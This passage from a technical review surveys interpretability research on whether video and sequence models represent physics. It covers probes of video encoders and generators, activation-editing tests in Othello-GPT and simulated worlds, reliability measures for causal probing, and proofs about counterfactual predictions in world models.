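In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of two video encoders, networks that turn a video into an internal summary and don't generate anything. V-JEPA 2 learns to predict a summary of the missing parts of a video, while VideoMAE-v2 learns to fill in the missing pixels.

One probe classified videos from the original *IntPhys* benchmark as possible or impossible. Its accuracy was near chance, at around 50%, in the early layers of V-JEPA 2, jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the model, and fell again towards the output. The jump came at the same relative depth in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Only the largest version of VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump.

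The early layers are a partial substitute for an untrained network, since they also transform the input nonlinearly but don't make plausibility readable. Joseph and colleagues found a similar jump when the probe detected shuffled frames, but not when it counted objects or classified images. The jump therefore seems to involve order over time rather than depth in general.

One experiment tested speed and direction separately, using short videos of a single ball moving in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only a third of the way through the layers. Earlier layers held some information about direction, scattered over different parts of the frame. After the one-third point, a direction probe trained on one half of the frame also worked on the other half.

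Direction and plausibility become readable at about the same depth, so the model might use one to judge the other. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces of activation space that the two sets of probes read. In layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2, the direction probes cover 136 of the 1,024 dimensions. Their subspace contains 12.9% of the plausibility subspace, no more than the 13.3% (136/1,024) that a random subspace of the same size would contain on average.

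### The case against an internal physics engine

A physics engine is a program that stores a few variables for each object, such as position and velocity, and uses the same variables for every calculation. Some psychologists think people reason about physics in a similar way. Joseph and colleagues argue that the encoders don't, for several reasons:

- Direction and plausibility have separate subspaces, whereas an engine would reuse direction to judge plausibility.
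- Direction takes up roughly 40 to 50 separate features, far more than a compact variable needs.
- Direction is readable from many parts of the frame instead of being stored with the object.
- Acceleration becomes readable as early as velocity, whereas an engine might be expected to work out velocity first.

The separate subspaces show that the probes for direction and plausibility read different information, but not that the encoder ignores direction when it works out plausibility. A ball moving left is just as plausible as one moving right, so direction alone doesn't predict plausibility. But a physics engine could use a ball's velocity to check whether the ball had passed through a wall, then store the result in a separate variable. Probes would find direction and plausibility in different places there too.

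The acceleration result has a simpler problem, which is that a probe can get acceleration right from the ball's speed alone. In those videos the ball always starts from rest and every clip has the same length, so a ball with twice the acceleration is moving twice as fast at every moment. It would therefore be surprising if speed and acceleration became readable at different depths in the model.

The number of features and their spread across the frame are better evidence, because a tidy set of variables for each object would be smaller and less spread out. But Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to video generators. In the three generators that Kneifl and colleagues tested, the activations around the object gave better readings than an average over the whole clip, even though they made up only 1% to 2% of the total. That is closer to storing variables with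 the object, but it doesn't show that the generators calculate with them as a physics engine would.

### Esmati's case that generators know more than they show

Video generators often break the laws of physics, as they did in What-If World and CausalCascade. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that video diffusion models nevertheless contain physical information that their videos don't reflect.

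A diffusion model normally starts from noise and removes it in steps. To get activations for videos whose plausibility they already knew, Esmati and colleagues ran these steps in reverse, from the clean latent of an existing video back to noise, and recorded the activations along the way. They did this for three fairly small models, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B, and trained linear probes on the activations to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

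On *IntPhys* and a similar benchmark, InfLevel, the probes on WAN-1.3B averaged 81.27%, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, the best-known encoder size in the comparison. The same kind of probe on the clean latent scored 50%, no better than guessing. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model constructs the information itself. The probes also recovered a thrown ball's starting velocity, with an R² of at least 0.88. On the harder *IntPhys 2*, every model scored about 55% to 68%, and the generators did no better overall than the encoders.

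The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less impressive than it looks because the figures average over all layers. An encoder that scores 50% in the first third of its layers and 85% in the rest averages only 73%. WAN's best layer reached 88.9%, within the range Joseph and colleagues found in V-JEPA 2's better layers.

The ranking also depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger version of LTX-Video against five encoders on pairs of similar videos with opposite answers. Linear probes on LTX-Video got both videos right in 50.2% of pairs, slightly more than on any encoder. With more powerful probes that can relate different moments to each other, LTX-Video scored 83.0%, while the encoders scored 90% to 95%. A generator can therefore outscore an encoder on a linear probe only because its information is easier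 to extract, even if the encoder contains more.

A larger gap in the argument is that Esmati and colleagues fed the models existing videos, including impossible ones, and didn't compare the activations with anything the models generated from them. The evidence that generated videos break physical laws comes from other studies. A model's activations could indicate that an existing video is impossible even if the model lacks the information it needs to generate a possible one.

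### Ghorbani's test against the model's own estimate

A diffusion model produces a guess at the finished result at every step. For a model that predicts noise, rearranging the earlier formula for a noisy clip gives this clean estimate:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t

In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) points out that the network computes this estimate from its activations and the noisy input, so the estimate can't contain any information that those two lack. If a probe on the activations beats one on the estimate, the information may just be easier to use in the activations. To find hidden knowledge, a tester has to read the estimate as carefully as the activations and check whether the activations add anything.

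Ghorbani looked for physical variables in the activations of models that generate human movement from text. These models output joint positions, so the physics of each movement can be calculated exactly. The study covers two versions of MDM, which take 50 and 1,000 denoising steps, and MotionDiffuse. Ghorbani recorded each model's activations as it generated movements, then tried to predict properties of the finished movement from the activations a fifth of the way through generation.

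These are the R² scores for the 50-step model. Balance measures whether the body's centre of mass, adjusted for its motion, is over the feet. The fall rate comes from a separate set of prompts about jumping.

| Source of the prediction | Balance | Fall rate in jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Value calculated directly from the clean estimate | 0.784 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe on one layer | 0.850 | 0.374 |
| Tuned probe on the clean estimate | 0.889 | 0.351 |
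| Tuned probe on one layer | 0.863 | 0.427 |
| Tuned probe on both | 0.889 | 0.428 |

With equally tuned probes, balance can be read more accurately from the estimate than from the layer, and adding the layer to the estimate gains nothing. The usual kind of comparison, shown in the first two rows, suggests instead that the layer carries more information about balance. Across all three models, adding a layer gained at most 0.01 for balance and for whether the feet were off the ground.

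A null result can also mean that the test isn't sensitive enough. To check for this, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the activations and ran the same procedure. It detected signals as small as 0.005 in R² for balance. For flight, it detected signals that small only when the score compared movements from the same prompt at the same moment.

The fall rate is an exception. Adding a layer's activations raised R² by 0.077 in the 50-step model and 0.076 in the 1,000-step model. In MotionDiffuse the gain was 0.025 and disappeared in one of the repeat runs. The gain in MDM fell to 0.043 by 40% of the way through denoising and below 0.02 by 60%. So early on, MDM's activations contain some information about how fast a body will fall that the probes couldn't find in its estimate, but later the probes can find most of it there. The estimate must contain this information by the end, because it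 then determines the finished movement.

### Plausibility in the compressed video

Ghorbani also re-examined the evidence that a video model's clean latent contains no information about plausibility. Esmati and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole clip before probing them. Their public code doesn't include the test of the latent, so Ghorbani reconstructed that test by averaging the latent the same way. Rearranging the latent's frames in time doesn't change this average, so the average hides most of what happens when an object vanishes or jumps.

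Ghorbani tested readouts of Wan 2.1's latent on 360 *IntPhys* videos. Every linear readout performed near chance, even those that kept the order of events. But a readout based on the size of the change between neighbouring moments in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid picked the impossible video in 77.9% of pairs. As with speed in the two-frame example, taking the absolute value made the information readable.

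The latent therefore contains information about plausibility, but a linear probe cannot read it. The diffusion model may still help by making this information more accessible. When judging one video at a time, Ghorbani's best readout scored 62.1%, compared with the 81.27% that Esmati and colleagues reported for WAN's activations, although their figure also includes a second benchmark.

Detecting an impossible event may not require much knowledge of motion. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) used image encoders that had never trained on video and measured how irregularly the encoders' summaries changed from frame to frame. Single encoders picked out the impossible video in 78% to 81% of pairs from *LikePhys* and 59% to 62% of pairs from *IntPhys 2*. The measures give the same result whether a video runs forwards or backwards, so they can't reflect knowledge of the order of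 cause and effect. A probe that separates possible from impossible videos might rely on similar irregularities.

Esmati and colleagues showed that plausibility is easy to read from the activations of three small video generators when they process existing videos. Kneifl and colleagues extended this to quantities such as gravity in models with 5 to 14 billion parameters. Ghorbani found that, in three models of human movement, nearly all the apparent hidden knowledge about balance and flight was also in the models' own estimates. This weakens the argument for hidden knowledge in video models but doesn't refute it, because Ghorbani didn't compare a video generator's activations with its own estimate. Ghorbani proposes such a test, for example with the fall rate of an object in a generated video.

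The answer affects how people use these probes. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (Tang, Zhong and Ding, 2026) uses one to drop unpromising videos partway through generation. With CogVideoX-2B, this took 37% less time than finishing four videos and choosing the best, and gave similar results. In Ghorbani's motion models, simply checking the estimate for floating bodies needed no training and saved about as much computation as a probe on the activations.

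### What a readable variable implies for swap tests

A probe checks only whether a value is present in a model's activations, so it can't replace a swap test, which checks whether an outcome depends on its cause. In the two-ball collision, a probe could recover both masses and the striking ball's speed from a network that still gives the struck ball the wrong speed. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that their probes recover physical states, not the laws that connect them.

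A model's activations may reveal a variable that seems to require prediction even if the model didn't predict it. In their collision videos, activations for the moments before impact revealed much about the speed afterwards. But the diffusion model receives the whole noisy clip at once, so it could have taken that speed from later frames instead of predicting it.

A variable that can be read from a model's activations may also have no effect on its output, as with the attention heads that track who did what in a sentence. Esmati and colleagues found plausibility easiest to read in block 22 of WAN's 30 blocks, but adding noise to blocks 3 to 5 reduced the plausibility of its videos most. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, therefore treat whether a variable can be read and whether the model uses it as separate questions.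 In their small prediction models, removing the activations associated with contact worsened collision predictions, but the evidence for object permanence was mixed.

Researchers can also run a swap test on a probe. Kneifl and colleagues trained probes on one kind of scene and then changed the background, the camera angle, the number of balls or the object's shape, for example by replacing a ball with a can. They kept each probe's weights but fitted a new scale and offset on ten videos. The median R² was still 0.876 for Wan 2.1 and 0.905 for CogVideoX-1.5, but only 0.295 for Open-Sora 2.0, down from 0.842 on the original scenes. The Open-Sora probes had apparently relied on features of the original scenes that didn't hold in the changed ones.

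Probes could help explain why mass swaps fail in generated video. The model may not have encoded the new mass from the prompt, or it may not capture how mass affects motion. If a probe could recover the new mass from the activations around the ball, the failure would lie in how the model used that information. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the activations might encode mass in a form the probe can't detect. Kneifl and colleagues' results don't settle this, since they left the prompts empty and heavier balls were visibly larger. Even if a probe could recover the mass, a researcher would still have to change it inside the network and see whether the collision changed.

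## Editing a model's internal state and checking the result

Researchers can run a swap test inside a network to find out whether it uses a variable that a probe can read. They change the activations that seem to hold the variable, let the network finish its computation, and compare the output with what would follow if the world had changed in the same way.

The comparison needs a correct answer for the changed world, so much of this work uses board games and simulations with exactly known rules.

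### Flipping one disc in Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, with no board and no rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

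Nonlinear probes predicted the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers picked one disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction flipped to the opposite colour. They repeated this at several consecutive layers because later layers partly undid the change.

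Suppose it is black's turn, C4 is empty, D4 is white and E4 is black. Black can play C4 because that traps the disc on D4 between C4 and E4. If an edit turns D4 black, there is no white disc to trap there, so the model should stop predicting C4 unless another line makes it legal.

Editing the model's internal state cut its prediction errors from an average of 2.68 per board to 0.12, scored against the edited board and counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits cut errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have included such a board, so this is good evidence that the model computes legal moves from the disc positions it stores.

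The original linear probes read the board poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the probes classified discs as black or white. A linear probe that instead classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move was right 99.6% of the time at its best layer. The researchers could then flip a disc in the model's internal board state just by adding a vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors per board.

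Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. It may have a shortcut for nearly full boards. But edits to the model's internal board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so any such shortcut doesn't replace that board entirely.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

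Instead of calculating new values with a probe, a researcher can copy them from another run of the same network. This takes three steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that are supposed to hold the variable.
2. Run it on a second input, the base, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the answer from a simple causal model in which the same variable has been swapped.

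If every such swap has the same effect in the network and in the simple model, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning it faithfully summarizes how the network computes its answers. *PLOT* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps on which the two agree.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. With rounded weights, its two hidden units are:

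h₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

h₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher thinks h₁ holds the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so changing the first input to 1 should make the answer "true". But h₁ from the source (0.60) and h₂ from the base (0.94) add up to 1.54, so the network answers "false".

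The hypothesis fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees separates the inputs, and every swap then gives the right answer. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, learns such rotations in larger networks.

Accuracy can be high despite a failure of this kind. Swapping h₁ gives the right answer in 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, or 94%. The swap should change the answer in only four combinations, so a network whose answer never changed after a swap would still score 75%.

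Even perfect accuracy does not always show what a network stores. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with a language model judging whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. The swapped activations seemed to hold the relation between the two words, for example that a dog is a mammal, but further analysis showed that they held the two words separately.

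Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. A successful swap is therefore informative about the network only if the map is restricted, for example to rotations, but they see no principled way to decide how complex to let it be.

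### Three editors and a score

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) asked what makes a variable editable. They used the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, and changed only the world it learned from. They then used three editors to try to set its activations z to match a new simulator state s*.

Pseudoinverse injection starts from a linear probe, f(z) = Wz + b, and makes the smallest change to the activations that gives the desired reading:

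z* = z + α·W⁺(s* − f(z))

W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts a change in the reading into a change in the activations, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose the probe reads 3z₁ + 4z₂ and both activations are 1, so the reading is 7. Raising it to 12 with α = 1 means adding 5 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.6, 0.8) to the activations. The new activations are 1.6 and 1.8, which give a reading of 3 × 1.6 + 4 × 1.8 = 12.

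Gradient steering adjusts the activations in small steps until a nonlinear probe gives the desired reading, as in the first Othello experiments.

The inverse map uses a separate network g instead of a probe. This network learns to predict the model's activations from the simulator's state, and its prediction, z* = g(s*), replaces the activations for the latest move or frame at one layer.

All three editors learn only from ordinary pairs of activations and simulator states, whereas distributed alignment search trains on the answers its swaps are supposed to produce.

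To score an edit, Brodjian and colleagues take the parts of the output that should change. They measure the distance of the edited prediction from the correct new output (d_edit) and from the correct original output (d_uned):

Edit Index = (d_uned − d_edit) / (d_uned + d_edit)

Suppose a pixel should change from 0 to 0.8 and the edited model predicts 0.6. Then d_edit is 0.2, d_uned is 0.6, and the index is 0.4/0.8, or +0.5. A perfect edit scores +1, and a prediction that still matches the original scores −1.

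A second score, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. It is 1 if the new output is predicted perfectly, 0 if the edit doesn't improve the prediction, and negative if the edit makes it worse. An edit that moves the right pixels but ruins the rest of the picture therefore gets a high index and a low fidelity. Brodjian and colleagues count an editor as successful if its index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

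### Simpler rules, less editable boards

Brodjian and colleagues trained models on standard Othello and three simpler versions. In two of them, a player may place a disc anywhere next to one of their own, without trapping anything. In two, discs never change colour. The edit flips one disc after 20 moves. In this table, a probe score of 1 means perfect readings, and the last three columns give the Edit Index:

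| Rules | Linear probe | Injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The probe reads the board perfectly in the last row, yet editing it does almost nothing. Without any edit, the index is −0.98.

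Under these rules every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe needs only information about which squares are occupied, and it scores 1.000 even on an untrained network. The model does not need to store colour separately, and its training data contain no examples of what would happen if a disc had the other colour.

The third row is harder to explain, because colour does affect which moves are legal there. Every flipped board is unreachable under those rules, since the number of discs of each colour depends only on the number of moves. But this can't fully explain the result, because the standard model accepts unreachable boards about as well as reachable ones.

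An inverse map trained only on positions after 20 moves succeeded on the third version, with an index of +0.86. It also worked after 18 or 22 moves but failed after 19 or 21, when the other player is about to move. The model evidently has activations that represent the flipped disc, but a single map for all stages of the game doesn't find them. An edit may therefore fail because the editing method is poor, and the overall pattern is weaker evidence that the model lacks the variable than that simple rules make a board harder to edit.

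### A world of moving discs

The second environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs of different brightness move at constant speed across a flat area without colliding. An observer sees them as a single row of 128 pixels, each showing the nearest disc in that direction or nothing. The model predicts the next row. An edit to its internal state moves one disc to a new place, and the prediction should show it there.

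A linear probe reads the positions and velocities well, with a score of 0.872. But injection raises the index only from its unedited value of −0.93 to −0.10, and gradient steering raises it only to −0.16, while the inverse map raises it to +0.59. Injection and gradient steering move the prediction away from the old picture without producing the new one, and their fidelity is only 0.04.

To see why, Brodjian and colleagues applied the inverse map at different depths. In standard Othello it worked only around the middle of the network, where the model seems to compress the list of moves into a board before working out the legal moves. In Rayworld it worked at most depths, and generally worked better in the later ones. When they fed the activations from each depth straight into the output layer, a rough version of the next row appeared after three of the eight blocks, and most of the row after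 five.

The model apparently sharpens a picture of the next row from layer to layer and may never represent the discs' positions in the form the simulator uses. The inverse map seems to succeed by writing part of that picture.

As a control, Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate small network to draw the next row directly from the simulator's state. Its own drawings scored +0.61, about the same as the inverse map's +0.59. This weakens the inverse map's success as evidence about the model, because the map could be doing much of the conversion from position to picture, with the model only completing the picture.

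The model isn't simply recalling examples, since averaging the activations from the ten most similar training states gave an index of only +0.33. It can also respond well to the right activations. When the researchers ran it on a full history of the changed world and copied the resulting activations into the original run, the index reached +0.77 after three blocks and +0.91 at the end. The value at the end is weak evidence about internal variables, because copying the final activations amounts to copying the answer.

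Steering improved when the target described how a disc looks instead of giving its exact coordinates. Brodjian and colleagues used categories for how wide the disc appears and where in the row it is. With five pixels, injection rose from +0.14 to +0.51 and gradient steering from −0.10 to +0.60. Part of this gain comes from using categories rather than coordinates, since evenly spaced position bins also helped gradient steering in a test with eight pixels.

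### What prediction requires a model to keep apart

Brodjian and colleagues explain these results with causal states, an idea from a field called computational mechanics. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. Two histories, x and x′, belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may be observed later:

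P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u

Here u stands for future inputs chosen from outside, such as where a camera will point.

In the two-ball collision, doubling both masses leaves the speeds unchanged. A model that only has to predict speeds therefore doesn't need the total mass, and editing the total in its internal state might not change its predictions. If the model might also have to predict a ball's reading on a scale, it has to distinguish the original masses from the doubled ones.

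Vafa and colleagues used the same principle when they compared taxis at the same corner. Despite their name, causal states are defined by prediction. They come closer to Pearl's level of intervention only when the future inputs include actions that someone can choose freely.

In Othello without flipping under standard placement, a disc's square determines its colour in every history, so the causal state doesn't include colour as a separate fact. In standard Othello, the legal moves depend on a board that is a complicated function of past moves, and few simpler summaries may predict as well. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that Rayworld's causal state is coarser than the exact positions and velocities, because one fixed observer never needs all of them.

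Incomplete information about the discs' positions can't fully explain why steering fails. In another version of Rayworld, five observers stand around the discs, and their combined views determine the positions far better. The linear probe's score rises to 0.979, but injection reaches only +0.02. A causal state specifies which cases a model must distinguish, but not how the model must encode them. The model could store the same information as five pictures, and moving its internal state along a probe's direction might not change those pictures correctly.

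The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. Brodjian and colleagues trained new models in which each row is shown from a different viewpoint. The model has to process the current row before it receives the next viewpoint, then draw the next row from the result of that step alone. Its internal state therefore has to work for every possible viewpoint.

With eight pixels, this raised the score for injection from +0.21 to +0.55 and for gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42. When the drawing step had access to the whole history, injection's score fell to −0.79. This fits the explanation, because the model could then combine the information after receiving the viewpoint. With 128 pixels, injection's score rose only from −0.02 to +0.20, which still counts as a failure.

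The scores also cover only the first prediction after an edit. At the next step, the transformer rereads the original history, which contradicts the edit. In 32 Rayworld cases, the inverse map's index was +0.61 for the first prediction and −0.63 one step later. Edits lasted when the researchers also rewrote the earlier frames, but this required running the discs' motion backwards, which is easy only in such a simple world. All the models were small transformers, so the results may not hold for large video generators.

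### Steering models of real and simulated video

Researchers have also edited the activations of existing video models, though not all of them checked the effect on an output. Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction of motion represented in a video encoder's activations. Editing along one to five probe directions left an average error of more than 50 degrees, while editing along about 20 reduced it from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. They measured the error with a separate probe that wasn't used in the edit. This shows that the edit affected more than the probes used to make it, but not that the encoder uses the direction of motion for anything.

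Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, steered physical plausibility in the video encoder VideoMAE. A probe at layer 5 classified *IntPhys* videos as possible or impossible with 70.1% accuracy. Alam added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations at that layer. Adding enough of this vector made the probe classify every video as impossible, and subtracting it made the probe classify every video as possible.

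Alam concludes that the model's physical reasoning can be steered, but the test is circular because the same probe supplied the direction and measured the result. If the probe's score is w·h + b, adding α·w/|w| to the activations h always raises the score by α·|w|. The same is true of a probe trained on random labels.

Alam also reports that the edit works at layers 0 to 5 but has no effect at layers 6 to 11, and takes this as evidence that the physics is localised. But the judging probe reads layer 5, which the network computes before layer 6, so later edits can't affect the probe's result, wherever the model stores plausibility. VideoMAE doesn't generate video in this experiment, so there is no output to check. Alam proposes connecting the edited activations to a decoder, which would provide one.

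Kneifl and colleagues did check generated video. When they added a probe's direction to a video diffusion model's activations, the ball rolled the opposite way. This is better evidence that the model uses the variable. However, a ball can roll either way under the same physical laws, so the result shows that the edit controls the motion more than it shows that the model represents the motion's consequences. An equivalent test for mass would edit the model's representation of one ball's mass before a collision and compare both balls' final speeds with the collision formulas.

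### Damage to other variables

An edit can change the output for the wrong reason if it also alters a variable the researcher meant to leave alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in BERT, an older language model. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb must agree with "boy". The edit changes the subject's stored grammatical number from singular to plural, so the model should prefer "lock". It should not affect the stored number of "keys".

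Separate probes check both properties. Completeness measures how fully the target has taken its new value, and selectivity measures how little the other property has changed. Both run from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. These are the results for three methods at the last layer:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
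| AlterRep, which sets a new value with linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which sets a new value with a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP, which tries to erase the value | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

Stronger edits generally changed the target more completely but did more damage. No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12.

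Brodjian and colleagues saw similar damage when they changed two discs at once in a version of Othello with adjacent placement and no flipping. On boards that no game can reach, the inverse map's edit had the intended effect, scoring +0.65 on the squares that should change, but it spoiled much of the remaining prediction, with a fidelity of only 0.08.

An edit can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common editing methods do this, including a version of distributed alignment search. They also built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B to show how such states can mislead. One of its units outputs max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is zero for every natural input.

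To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes. One natural B has activations (0, 0, 1, 0), which become (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit now outputs 0.5, which alone makes the network answer A. The edit has activated a pathway that the network never uses for real inputs, even though it appears to confirm that the researcher has found how the network recognises class A.

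This could also happen in Othello, where many edited boards can't occur in a game. An accidental pathway could easily flip a choice between two classes, but it is much less likely to produce the correct set of legal moves on 1,000 boards. A detailed prediction about the output therefore makes an editing test more convincing, as does checking that the rest of the output stays the same.

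## What can be proved about causal models from predictions and behaviour

The experiments described so far each test particular models and changes. Researchers have also proved general results about what can be inferred from a system's predictions and choices, regardless of how it works inside. A model can predict the effects of every action perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. But an agent that does well under enough different conditions must have learned a great deal about its environment.

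### Two worlds with the same predictions

Imagine a delivery robot that takes either the left or the right path to a house each day. It can't see in advance whether a path is clear, and over many days it gets through half the time on each path. At least two worlds fit this record:

- In the flood world, a coin toss decides whether both paths are clear or both are under water.
- In the barrier world, exactly one path is clear, and a coin toss decides which.

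Let u be 1 if the left path is clear and 0 if it isn't. Going left gives the outcome u in both worlds. Going right gives u in the flood world and 1 − u in the barrier world.

| | Flood world | Barrier world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting through on the left | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of getting through on the right | 50% | 50% |
| The robot got through on the left. Would the right have worked? | Yes | No |
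| The robot got stuck on the left. Would the right have worked? | No | Yes |
| Share of days when going right instead of left turns success into failure | 0% | 50% |

The worlds lead to the same predictions for every action but opposite answers about any particular day. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves the result with a version in which u can be any number from 0 to 1.

More data doesn't help, because the robot takes only one path a day. Any list of choices and results is equally likely in both worlds, so even a million days of records can't show which world the robot is in. In the version with numbers from 0 to 1, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, whatever outcome the robot has just seen. Its average squared error is 1/12, the same as if the robot had never seen the outcome.

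This assumes that the model already has the right probability for each action, which training on records doesn't guarantee. Suppose the outcome is 1 or −1 and the action has no effect on it, but whoever chose the actions could predict the outcome and picked the matching action 90% of the time. A model trained on those records would predict an average outcome of 0.8 after one action and −0.8 after the other, because it would learn the association between action and outcome rather than the effect of intervening. The robot's two worlds remain indistinguishable even when the model predicts the effects of interventions correctly.

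### Why a better generator doesn't help

A generative model seems to offer a way out. It turns random noise into an outcome, so a user could work out which noise would have produced the observed outcome and then reuse that noise with the other action. If T_a is the model's map from noise to outcomes under action a, and y is the observed outcome, the answer for action a′ would be

y′ = T_a′(T_a⁻¹(y))

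Training doesn't determine which noise under one action corresponds to which noise under another. Suppose the noise is a coin flip, and the model shows the robot getting through on heads whichever path it takes. If heads and tails are swapped for the right path only, the model still shows success half the time on each path, so it gets the same score on every test of its predictions, but all its counterfactual answers are reversed. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that any such relabelling that preserves the distribution of the noise leaves the predictions unchanged. The counterfactual answers also stay the same only if the relabelling is the same for every action, in which case it cancels out.

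This matters for the common practice of giving both outputs the same random seed, as Li and colleagues did in CausalCascade. A shared seed may well reduce chance differences between the two videos, but ordinary training does not ensure that it represents the same hidden circumstances under both prompts.

The noisy two-ball collision, where the bounciness is hidden, has the same gap. The struck ball leaves at a speed of 3 or 2.25 with the original masses and 1 or 0.75 after the swap. A model that has learned only these speeds and their probabilities could pair 2.25 with either swapped speed, but the equations pair it with 0.75.

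A deterministic simulator with a fully known state has no noise to relabel. If the state includes the bounciness, each choice of masses has exactly one outcome. Running the collision twice from the same state with different masses therefore gives both the interventional and the counterfactual result.

### Assumptions that supply the missing link

Outside such a simulator, a counterfactual answer requires an assumption about how the outcomes of different actions are related. In the collision, the struck ball left at 2.25, and the question is how fast it would have left with the masses swapped. The correct answer is 0.75. The answers below follow from several different assumptions.

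| Assumption | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ignore the observed speed and give the average for swapped masses | 0.875 |
| Hidden circumstances add the same amount under either choice of masses | Shift the observed speed by the predicted difference | 0.5 |
| Hidden circumstances never change the ranking of outcomes | Match the slower result with the slower result | 0.75 |
| The equations are known | Infer the bounciness and recalculate | 0.75 |

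A paired run with the same bounciness would also give 0.75. The additive method uses the formula

estimate = observed outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the actual action

which here gives 2.25 + 0.875 − 2.625 = 0.5. That is further from the truth than ignoring the observed speed. Bounciness changes the struck ball's speed by 0.75 with the original masses but only 0.25 after the swap, so it doesn't add a fixed amount. Ranking works here, but it would fail in the barrier world, where the better outcome on one path always goes with the worse outcome on the other.

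*Counterfactual World Models* argues that the additive formula is still a good approximation for many physical systems. For example, suppose a boat's propeller and a hidden current push it separately. Over a short time, the current carries the boat about equally far on any heading, so the difference between its predicted and actual positions on one heading indicates where it would have ended up on another. The error is small if the time step is short, and as a share of the variance due to the current, it shrinks with the square of the step.

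On four simulated tasks, applying the formula without retraining the model raised the explained variance in counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. In a planning test, the system had to look back at one event and choose a command that would have reached a goal in it. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome. Using the observed outcome can therefore more than make up for a model's errors.

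However, the scores cover positions that the robot controls fairly directly, such as wrist angles, and not how objects move after contact. According to the paper, the method can fail when there is contact or when a disturbance scales the action, and the two-ball collision involves both.

Ordinary data can sometimes show that the additive assumption is false. For example, the struck ball's two possible speeds are 0.75 apart with the original masses and 0.25 apart after the swap, but a fixed shift would not change the gap. Data can never confirm the assumption, however. The robot's outcomes are equally spread out on both paths, so they give no sign that the formula works in the flood world and fails in the barrier world.

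### The chance of doing harm

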